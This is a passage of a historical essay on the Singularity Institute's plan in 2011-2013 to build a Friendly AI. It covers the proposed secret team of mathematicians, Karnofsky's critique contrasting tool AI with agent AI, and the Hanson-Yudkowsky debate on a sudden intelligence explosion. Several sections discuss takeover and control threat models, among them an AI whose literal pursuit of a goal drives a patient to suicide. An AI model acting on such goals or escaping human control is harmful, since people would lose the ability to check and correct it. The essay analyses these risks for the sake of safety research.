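Some readers who discussed Reinhart's findings thought secrecy was a bad strategy even for safety. One argued that careful groups recognize each other by what they share, because sharing requires sacrifice, and that a secretive group looks selfish and gets no help. Another replied that if only the careful groups publish, the careless ones gain an advantage. Neither could settle this without knowing what the Institute was withholding. Yudkowsky's admission that he could not yet formalize the argument about Gandhi suggests that the Institute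 was not withholding a solution to the main problem.

Secrecy explains only part of what the Institute failed to publish. Kaj Sotala (2011) compared it with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, but had to take most of the Singularity Institute's achievements from its blog because it had no report of its own. Muehlhauser admitted that he was starting from "pretty close to 0 on transparency". According to Shulman, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to communicate it to academics. The Institute listed decision theory among the non-dangerous subjects, so fear of helping rivals is a poor explanation for the delay. Yudkowsky had said that his own theory would take a long series of posts to write up.

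Open discussion of decision theory also helped the Institute recruit. Dai wrote that discussing it on LessWrong had produced significant progress and a group of people with a strong interest in the subject, some of whom became the Institute's research associates. But Shulman acknowledged that there had not been "much of a core FAI team and research program to assimilate people into". The plan was for Yudkowsky to return to AI full-time when his book was finished, and take on more people then.

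## The 2012 proposal for a team of mathematicians

In August 2011 the Institute published its first strategic plan. Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) that he had spent more than a hundred hours on it as an intern, working with everyone in the organisation. The plan's three strategies were to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, to gather people and money, and to run the organisation better.

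Under the first strategy, the Singularity Institute planned to clarify the open problems and then find people who could solve them. Staff would visit universities, get to know professors of relevant subjects, and attend the Math Olympiad and events run by TopCoder, a programming contest site. If donations stayed level, the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates. An extra $500,000 a year would pay for two more full-time researchers, large prizes for solving important problems, workshops, and places for professors on sabbatical. It would also pay for a two-week summer programme for students who had qualified for olympiad training or finished in the top 50 of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

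That was a large sum for an organisation with less than $1 million a year in funding, yet it would have paid only for theoretical research. The plan included no programmers for an AI and no date for starting one, and it did not specify what the Institute would do after a problem was solved. Yudkowsky was still saying that year that he intended to implement and run an AI, but the plan the board ratified did not mention this.

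Even the first task, clarifying the problems, went slowly. One reader commenting on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* on LessWrong thought the prizes were premature. The reader wrote that technical people cared less about cash than about a good open problem, and that the hard part was stating the problem formally. Someone at the Institute replied that this work was under way, but in June 2012 Muehlhauser was still looking for the resources to finish it. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he estimated that a document setting out the problems would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. He had first suggested the document in April 2011. He also wrote that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA sequence of a synthetic supervirus.

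### Six qualities and five steps

In the December 2011 video, Muehlhauser said what he would probably do with $100 million. The Institute would argue for its mission in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and pay those it convinced to work together in one building. In June 2012 he proposed something cheaper. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* was part of a series of posts on how donors could "purchase" a reduction in AI risk. About half of it was about improving the organisation, with items such as a bookkeeper, a better website and an endowment for core researchers. The rest was about finding what he called "superhero mathematicians", who would need six main qualities:

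- Mathematical ability, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
- Trustworthiness, because most of the work would be on AI architectures, which could become more dangerous if people less concerned with safety got hold of them.
- Altruism, because the fate of humanity might be in the team's hands.
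- Determination, because the problem was very difficult.
- Deep commitment to reducing AI risk, because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire someone away who knew dangerous things.
- Unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and help the group hold together.

Muehlhauser admitted that the number of qualified people on Earth "may be very close to 0". One reader thought this sounded terribly arrogant until one noticed the requirement of commitment to AI risk, and Muehlhauser edited the post to stress that requirement. His solution was to create the people he could not find. He thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other qualities, so he started with it:

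1. Find people with the mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Select the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

He did not estimate how many people would be left at the end. A critic in the discussion said there were fewer than 500 IMO medallists a year. If one in ten became committed, and one in ten of those passed the test of character, the Institute would get at most five people a year for the trial, even if it reached every medallist.

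The first step had begun on a small scale. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser described SPARC, a summer programme that would teach rationality to high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability and cost about $30,000. SPARC had no classes on existential risk, so it covered only half of the second step. A reader noticed that its week in August clashed with three of seven well-known summer programmes for similar students. The organisers had already filled SPARC's places by writing directly to students they wanted.

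Muehlhauser thought one of the best ways to reach mathematicians was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky. He wrote that a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. He wanted to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan, ship them to the United States and distribute them to leading departments.

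### Why mathematics replaced programming

In 2004 Emerson had wanted people who knew software engineering and cognitive science, neither of which is among Muehlhauser's six qualities. Emerson believed the design of the AI was almost finished, so he needed people to write the code. By 2012 the Institute had a list of questions instead of a design. In the video, Muehlhauser named some that he would have liked Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to work on. One was the problem of an agent that can rewrite itself, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had studied. Others were how an AI can keep the same goals when its basic picture of the world changes, and how it can have preferences about the world, not just about a reward signal. A programmer cannot start on these problems until somebody has defined a correct answer. Muehlhauser said that experiments would be a diversion from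 such problems at that point.

Some readers regretted the loss of cognitive science, arguing that if the AI was to act on human values, the team should include people who had studied how humans think. One participant replied that the tools of psychology were "vastly less accurate than necessary". Another explained that the hope was to find a general mathematical method for examining any decision-making system, including a human brain, and deducing what it would want to become. A team with such a method would need very little psychology. A third participant thought the plan was unlikely to succeed because science usually advances by collecting data.

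One reader based a longer objection on Muehlhauser's remark that most of the work was on AI architectures. If so, the reader argued, Friendly AI would be an invention, and inventors are rarely mathematicians. The Wright brothers needed little mathematics, and their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. The reader concluded that the Institute should look for the people who would otherwise build AGI first. Somebody offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples. The reader answered that engineers such as Tommy Flowers in Britain and Konrad Zuse in Germany had built the early computers, and that Zuse had probably never heard of Turing. Another participant noted that public-key cryptography came out of pure mathematics, and warned that a team without mathematicians might not recognise a result it needed.

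The Wright brothers are a good model only when people can recover from failure. They could test a wing, see it fail and build another, but the Institute believed that the first failure of a powerful AI might leave no chance to try again. People who share that belief have a reason to prefer mathematicians, while those who expect a long period of weak, correctable AIs, as Goertzel did, have a reason to prefer inventors.

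The Institute still required loyalty to the cause. Emerson's recruits had to be Singularitarians, and Muehlhauser's had to be committed to reducing AI risk. But the Institute no longer expected recruits to arrive convinced, which was one reason it looked for young people. Muehlhauser thought they were more open to radical ideas, less entrenched in careers, and better at inventing mathematics because ability declines with age. A reader asked whether he would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and he said he would not. Another reader quoted a 1988 review which found that mathematicians' output peaks around their late twenties or early thirties but the average quality of their contributions does not fall. The same reader then remembered citing studies that found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive.

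### Whether contests find the right people

One reader asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in an incomplete first round just in time, and thought such medals often reflected good teachers or enthusiastic parents. The reader also said that many able people never enter and that medallists are not especially altruistic, citing two former teammates who were studying medicine "to make money". Other readers said that contest problems are artificial, tutoring helps, and winners still need years of training before they can do research.

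Paul Christiano, a research associate of the Institute who had won a silver medal at the IMO, pointed out that Muehlhauser had asked for people at the medal-winning *level*, and that most people at that level have no medal. He thought that contests missed many capable people but produced far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. He called himself a very marginal medallist. Another reader took such modesty as a warning that people who do well in contests often put it down to luck, and said the Institute should therefore collect the names of everyone interested and judge them itself. Muehlhauser himself had assumed he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, a volunteer who later joined the staff, called and persuaded him.

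Somebody at the Institute asked for a better predictor of raw mathematical ability, and one participant suggested past research. But few teenagers have done any, and another participant pointed out that a student's project often owes much of its success to the adviser who chose the problem. A critic objected that recruiting teenagers meant waiting five to ten years before they could do basic research. The reply was that the Institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and existential risk. This answers the complaint about wasted time, but a team recruited this way in 2012 would still have started serious work between 2017 and 2022, a long delay for an organisation that hoped to finish first.

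A young mathematician suggested lowering the hiring standard. New theories need a few people with original ideas and many more who can understand and develop them, and the second group is much easier to hire. This would have been cheaper, but it would have added more people who might leave with the team's secrets.

### Dai's objections

Wei Dai questioned the character requirements. He thought a highly rational person would be quite uncertain about morality, and so might not come across as altruistic. If the Institute had to choose between a more altruistic candidate and a more rational one, he thought it should take the more rational one. He also doubted the requirement of deep commitment. A rational person might well think that reducing AI risk was the best thing to work on but would be ready to change their mind, so the Institute could end up selecting people who were reluctant to reconsider.

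One participant replied that the choice depended on how much altruism the Institute would lose and how much rationality it would gain. The participant argued that even somebody torn between selfishness and altruism should act more generously than most people do, since a small sacrifice can often help others a great deal. Dai was not convinced, because he might share more values with a less altruistic candidate. The other participant conceded that altruism might not be an advantage. Dai also had trouble telling trustworthiness apart from rationality, and somebody suggested that trustworthiness meant not taking the Institute's ideas or code to another project.

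Dai's most damaging criticism was about the team's balance of skills. The plan seemed to be for one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and Dai asked how the mathematicians would catch that person's mistakes. They could check whether a proof followed from its definitions, but the definition of "friendly" might itself be wrong. Dai wanted a more even split between philosophers and mathematicians. If the Institute could not find a second philosopher who was skilled enough, he wrote, that was reason enough not to build the team. He later supported this with an argument from the history of philosophy.

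Muehlhauser thanked Dai and said he was writing a follow-up that would incorporate these points. Another participant had the impression that the Institute's core staff almost equated mathematical talent with philosophical talent. According to another comment, studying mathematics improves a gifted philosopher but turns someone without that gift into a mathematician. Nobody in the discussion knew of a contest for finding philosophers.

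### Was it useful either way?

Muehlhauser wrote that it was not obvious that a Friendly AI team hosted at the Institute was the right path, and that the question needed much more research and debate. But he thought *building toward* such a team was worthwhile in any case, because it would leave the Institute better run and bring capable people to the cause.

This argument is convincing for the bookkeeper and the website, which the Institute needed whatever it did next, but less so for the mathematicians. Somebody trying to persuade AI companies or governments to be careful would not start by looking for olympiad medallists who could keep secrets. The argument also includes the benefits of preparing for a team but not the possible harms. One reader listed three: other AI researchers would dismiss warnings from a competitor, the search for mathematicians would make the Institute look like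 cranks who wanted proof of what they already believed, and a small organisation would divide its attention. Somebody replied that knowing how to design an AGI might earn the Institute more respect, but only if it published some of the work. The first reader then imagined a donor being put off by learning that the Institute was training high-school students to build an AI in secret.

Several people disliked the emphasis on preventing departures. One thought a former member working at Google might be useful because they could warn the Institute about dangerous projects there. Another wrote that if safety depended on perfect secrecy among even half a dozen researchers, the Institute should not, by its own standards, try to build a Friendly AI.

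Dai had already raised a further danger in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, a post that *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 16 May 2012. People at the Institute had told him that it was too early to reject the project, and that a team should first investigate whether it was feasible and safe. Dai thought this reasonable but worried that the investigators might not stay impartial. They could become overconfident, attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers, or unwilling to abandon years of work. Even if the group gave up, some members might leave and use what they had learned to build an AGI. Readers suggested safeguards, such as having a separate team judge feasibility or having rival teams attack each other's designs, as cryptographers do.

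Muehlhauser returned to the subject with Dai in September 2013. He said MIRI was "still years away" from recruiting a Friendly AI team, and he was less confident than Yudkowsky that it should ever try to build the AI itself. He thought a nonprofit's chances of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI were "pretty slim". He still considered it useful to gather very able young people and give them concrete problems, partly to find out how hard Friendly AI was and how much of it outsiders could do. Dai asked what MIRI had learned from this so far, and Muehlhauser answered, "Very little".

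Dai replied that the suggested safeguards would at least double the resources the project needed, and so slow it down relative to less careful builders. He also worried that people who came for the mathematics of Friendliness would move on to problems that made AI more powerful, publish the results and attract others. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the whole effort was a mistake. Muehlhauser did not answer in writing. Dai was due in town a few days later, and Yudkowsky had suggested that the three of them talk then.

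## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the Institute's replies

In May 2012, a month before Muehlhauser proposed his team of mathematicians, Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Institute. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and its readers kept asking about the Institute. GiveWell (2010) replied on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. At the time, GiveWell studied only a few fields, such as international aid. In 2011 it opened GiveWell Labs, a branch that would consider any cause, and Karnofsky felt he owed readers a full explanation.

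Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He thought that withholding funds would probably serve the Institute's mission better than donating, though he did not want to leave it with nothing. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a fund for later use. Many supporters had told him that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift. He rejected this argument, and noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too, so the Institute had to show that its plan had a reasonable chance of working.

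Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. The Institute sent him 13,940, in three pieces by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

### The danger of a Friendly AI

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had designed an AI far more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. He also supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He estimated that switching the AI on would still have a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would produce.

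Karnofsky admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this figure. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where experts with decades of practice still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use a wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. The AI might do exactly what its programmers intended, with catastrophic results they had not foreseen. Or its goals might be sound but its understanding of the world flawed, and nobody would notice until it had made large changes to its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people cannot try something, see what happens and adjust.

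In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky was criticising a caricature in which a proof alone makes an AI safe. He agreed that an AI with most plausible-looking goals would kill everyone even if somebody could prove those goals stable, so safety had to come mostly from proving the right thing. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many able people would miss something. Human values are complicated, he argued, but the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so there is a limit to how much a designer has to get right. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and "no penalty for guessing wrong".

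The Institute did not expect to have either. It believed that a wrong guess could be fatal, and a finite problem can still be too hard for the people working on it to solve in time. But Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky had not justified his number. General distrust of untested plans is a reason to expect trouble, but it does not show whether the risk is 50% or 90%.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI was very hard to build and added reasons of his own. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its ideas about what the world is made of. The most careful researchers humanity could produce might not be clever enough. Perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that made them ruler of the universe. But he thought the objection mattered only if Karnofsky could name something safer,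 because people who did not try to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly get an unfriendly one. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet, and that later tools and research might make them possible.

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers raised another problem with Muehlhauser's argument. An AI that was indifferent to people might kill them all, but an almost friendly one might keep them alive in a world worse than extinction. One participant thought the easiest way to build the second kind was to attempt a Friendly AI and "get the sign of something wrong". If so, a failed attempt could be worse than no attempt. Someone replied that a team that came to believe this during its work should reconsider its plans.

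### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed an alternative he considered safer, which he called a tool. Google Maps is an example: it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then shows the user that action and its likely consequences, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always write the calculation without the step that acts on it. In his view, the resulting tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anybody.

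An AGI that worked this way could help its makers design a safe agent. They could inspect its reasoning and use it to test proposed goals. Karnofsky thought it might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. He complained that the Institute assumed an AGI would be an agent, and that this encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

He had heard three replies and answered each of them:

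- **A self-improving AI must be an agent.** Programmers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop.
- **A tool would have to act in order to collect data.** It could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect.
- **Somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals.** Such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. The world would need security measures against them instead.

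Yudkowsky's main reply was that a safe tool would need almost the same team as a safe agent. He examined a program that Karnofsky had sketched during his 2011 conversation with Tallinn. It went through all possible actions, predicted and scored the outcome of each, and reported the best action. No real program could consider every action. Even with a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do, it took researchers 30 years to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. An AI that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would also need to understand what the user wanted, predict the world and explain its plans, and Karnofsky had not said how it would do any of these things.

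The explanation could itself be dangerous. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that it would work. If they then told the AI to prefer plans that people understand and predictions that come true, the result might be the one a LessWrong reader described, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

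Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to blame the Institute for not having discussed tools, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not seen them as the obvious solution either. Most software also acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued in the comments with a more precise example, AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan themselves. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using every possible program that might generate them, and that nobody can tell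 what those programs represent. AIXI can therefore aim for a particular pattern of inputs, but not for a state of the outside world. He added that even answering questions about a plan's effects requires knowledge of human values. If a plan for rescuing his grandmother from a fire would destroy her music collection, he wrote, the AI would have to recognize that this was worth mentioning.

Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly overcome such difficulties. He gave the example of Google Maps, which does not think as people do but makes useful predictions and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky objected that everyone in such debates has a favourite analogy, and that writing an AI is different from extending an ordinary program. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which combined 107 algorithms and produced recommendations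 that were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had understood it well enough to improve it. He asked for examples of software whose developers had needed a proof of safety before running it, and a reader suggested cryptography and space shuttle navigation.

Yudkowsky showed that a superhuman tool would be neither simple nor automatically safe, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he did not mean to completely deny a difference in safety. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. Neither answered Karnofsky's point that the seventh team would also ignore Friendliness theory. The old plan addressed this by having the Institute finish before the seventh team, but the Institute then had to defend its chances of finishing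 first.

### How much the plan assumed

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's work would matter only if the future took a very specific form. The Institute's theory seemed to require a sudden jump from the specialised software of 2012 to an AGI. If specialised programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any earlier theory would be useless. He had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet existed. He also argued that intelligence and friendliness might turn out to be hard to separate. Programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how much it helped people, so a program they considered intelligent already did roughly what they wanted. He thought there was a better than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

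Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what an FAI team was for. The team would consist of experts on "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", and part of their job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than commit to one design and hope that the future suited it. He also argued that the case for such a team did not depend on a sudden jump. Machines would eventually do most tasks, they would not necessarily do what people liked, research could improve the odds, and hardly anyone was doing it. He did not discuss the possibility that friendliness would come with intelligence.

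This was a good defence of research into AI safety, but a weak defence of the plan to build an AI. People can study which designs are dangerous without building an AI themselves or trying to be first. Karnofsky saw that the Institute now had several possible missions: to build a Friendly AI, to develop a theory that another team could use, or to reduce the risks of AI in any way it could. He thought donors could judge an organisation with a narrow task by whether it produced what it had promised. If the task was as broad as reducing risk, they had less to judge it by and needed more evidence that the organisation was exceptional. Muehlhauser confirmed that a self-improving agent acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes was "just one approach under consideration". He called Karnofsky's confusion understandable, and it was, since Yudkowsky had said the year before that he intended to implement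 and run an AI.

### Whether the Institute could do it

Karnofsky found no evidence that the Institute's staff were suited to "coordinating the construction of an FAI". The Institute wanted to develop an AI before anyone else, yet it had passed up chances to test itself on something smaller, such as a commercial product. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but had few of the achievements he would expect from such people. They spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. Thiel and Kurzweil supported the Institute, but Karnofsky had seen no statement by either that endorsed its specific views, and from their talks he thought they disagreed with those views. He also thought the 2009 theft showed a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

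Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft of the essay, he had told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered by the Institute in writing. In the comments, he recalled that when he became executive director he phoned the Institute's advisers, and most of them said nobody from the Institute had asked for their advice before. He had solved most problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had dealt with the same problem, and doing what they said. He also admitted that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought products would distract it from its main work.

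Yudkowsky also admitted that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this", and that the people he had hoped would run it while he did research or wrote essays had not succeeded either. In a later discussion he argued that choosing good mathematical problems was a different skill from managing a nonprofit, and that he had never claimed to be a good manager. This is a reasonable defence of a theorist, but a weaker one of somebody who means to lead a team to the first AGI, because he would have to find good people and keep them working together, or find a manager who could.

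Karnofsky had asked why an organisation that wanted to build a Friendly AI did so little work on one. Muehlhauser answered that until very recently the Institute had too little money and too few interested people to seriously begin forming a team. He said it would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community large enough to contain some potential "superhero mathematicians", and that essays and conferences were the way to get both. Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute existed to host researchers "once we have enough funding to find and recruit them". Yet in February 2011 its representatives had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. Both accounts could be true if the Institute had become ready to use more money by the time of the replies, but neither man explained in his reply what had changed.

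### What changed at the Institute

The critique did not persuade Yudkowsky to give up building an AI. In the exchange about AIXI he wrote of "My own FAI [Friendly AI] development plans", which included keeping parts of the AI understandable to its programmers as they built it. He expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and possibly where his plans would fail. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he still wanted to "just go do it".

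Muehlhauser was more doubtful, writing in June 2012 that a team hosted at the Institute was not obviously the right path. Karnofsky's essay, which Muehlhauser had read by then, may have contributed to his doubt, but the Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 had already left out any step toward writing an AI.

The improvements in management also began before the essay. Muehlhauser dated most of them from September 2011, when he and Louie Helm joined the staff. He credited Amy Willey, who was hired in December 2009, with other improvements, such as consolidating the bank accounts so that several people regularly checked them. Karnofsky had noticed the new leadership and expected some progress.

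Karnofsky had more influence on how the Institute explained itself. His questions prompted its first detailed answer on tool AI, and led Muehlhauser to describe the FAI team as experts on the whole problem instead of the builders of one particular AI. Under this description, the Institute could be useful even if somebody else wrote the AI. Muehlhauser presented this as a clarification, but it was very different from Emerson's promise in 2004 of the world's first AGI.

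### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk. By then he was leading the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. He described how his views had changed in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

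In 2012, Karnofsky thought the strongest evidence against the Institute was that so few experts endorsed it. He assumed that the relevant experts had a good counterargument they weren't bothering to state, and he guessed that it was the difference between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of appearing unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

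The biggest change came with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterargument did not exist and that no established field had the relevant expertise. He could think of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

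He also had a higher opinion of MIRI as an organisation, because it had improved its operations and seemed more focused. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for his organisation that year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records that MIRI received a grant despite reservations about its research.

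None of these reasons supports the plan to build Friendly AI. Karnofsky had come to agree that the danger was real and that MIRI had seen it early, but this does not imply that MIRI could build a safe AI before anyone else. He also disclosed a reason for his old scepticism that he had left out in 2012. The Institute's staff had seemed to think they might build an AGI themselves, well ahead of every other group, and he took this as a sign that they overestimated their abilities.

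Karnofsky had also become less hopeful about tools. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

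Today's language models partly support both sides. These very capable, general systems began by answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had imagined. But their developers now let them write and run programs, use websites and complete long tasks without approval at each step. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay in 2012 described the same progression in automating his own work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

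## Whether a small team could be first and could be right

The plan to build Friendly AI required a small team to finish ahead of everyone else without making a fatal mistake. In late 2008, Yudkowsky defended the claim that a small team could finish first against the economist Robin Hanson. Five years later, people whose views were much closer to his challenged the plan. Wei Dai argued that no team could trust its own philosophy enough to run a Friendly AI. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, argued that if a small team could solve the problem at all, fast AIs could probably solve it in weeks.

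### A few insights or thousands of small ones

MIRI later collected the 2008 posts and the transcript of a second, in-person debate from 2011 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden intelligence explosion. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. He also expected it to be local, happening inside one project rather than across the whole economy.

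Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of human brains or industry. He said he would also distrust the company if it talked about return on investment, since people who really believed in such a tool would not act that way.

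Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever had such a lead in such an important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that travelling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

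Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his improvements did not feed back quickly enough. He used "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a new resource or changes the competitor's own structure. Engelbart's engineers got a better mouse but their brains stayed the same, whereas a seed AI would improve the mind that did the work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than teams of people with tools do.

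In this exchange, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. For the Institute's plan to work, several things had to be true. The quality of an AI had to depend more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. The winner's lead had to grow faster than its rivals could copy it, so information could not leak much. Hanson also listed differences in resources as widening the gap, but the Institute was poor, so good ideas had to matter far more than money. And the lead had to be long enough for the extra work on Friendliness.

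Secrecy would help such a team only if Yudkowsky was right about where progress comes from. Hanson thought a closed team protects its few large insights but cuts itself off from the thousands of small ones. He advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to encourage whatever narrows the gaps between competitors, which was the opposite of the Institute's policy. He thought the first form of life had wiped out every trace of its competitors, but that the gains from farming and industry had spread much more widely, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

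AI has since developed in ways that don't fit either man's picture well. Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, but it achieved little. The methods that worked are simple by comparison, and a modest number of ideas account for much of the progress, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But those ideas spread quickly between competitors, and they needed enormous computing power and data to work well. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky still said that AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Instead, several very large companies have built the strongest systems, often within months of each other.

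This does not settle whether a foom will happen. Yudkowsky's claim was about the stage at which AIs do most of the work of improving AIs, and companies have only recently begun to hand much of that work over. One company may still pull far ahead of the others. But the Institute's plan also depended on a project with almost no money being able to reach that stage first. If a sudden jump happens, it will almost certainly happen at an organization that already owns a great many computers. The evidence therefore counts against the plan even if Yudkowsky is right about the jump.

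### What the history of philosophy suggests

Dai's objection would apply even to a team with no rivals. Shulman had written that he would expect a good FAI team to adopt very high standards of proof. Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, asked how a team could possibly meet them. Any design for a Friendly AI relies on philosophical assumptions, many of which might become permanent rules for the world the AI creates, "whether we like it or not". But philosophers have agreed on a final answer to almost none of their important problems.

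The "outside view" in Dai's title means judging a project by how similar projects turned out, while the inside view looks at the project's own details. Yudkowsky had written that the outside view does better than the inside view when the problems resemble each other, people are too optimistic, and unforeseen trouble is common. Dai asked whether anyone wanted to argue that this rule was wrong or did not apply here.

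The more answers a design needs, the harder it is to get them all right. Suppose a team needs ten and is 90% sure of each. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is too low when the future of humanity is at stake.

One participant called Dai's evidence a selection effect, because once people solve a philosophical problem they start calling it science. Dai replied that people could easily check proposed solutions to most of those problems, by experiment or by following a proof. Solutions to the problems in a Friendly AI design did not look so easy to check. Someone else cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers. On major questions, those who took a side typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers acknowledged that physicists also disagree about the big questions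 they currently face. He predicted that surveys going back centuries would show less convergence in philosophy than in other fields, but nobody has such surveys.

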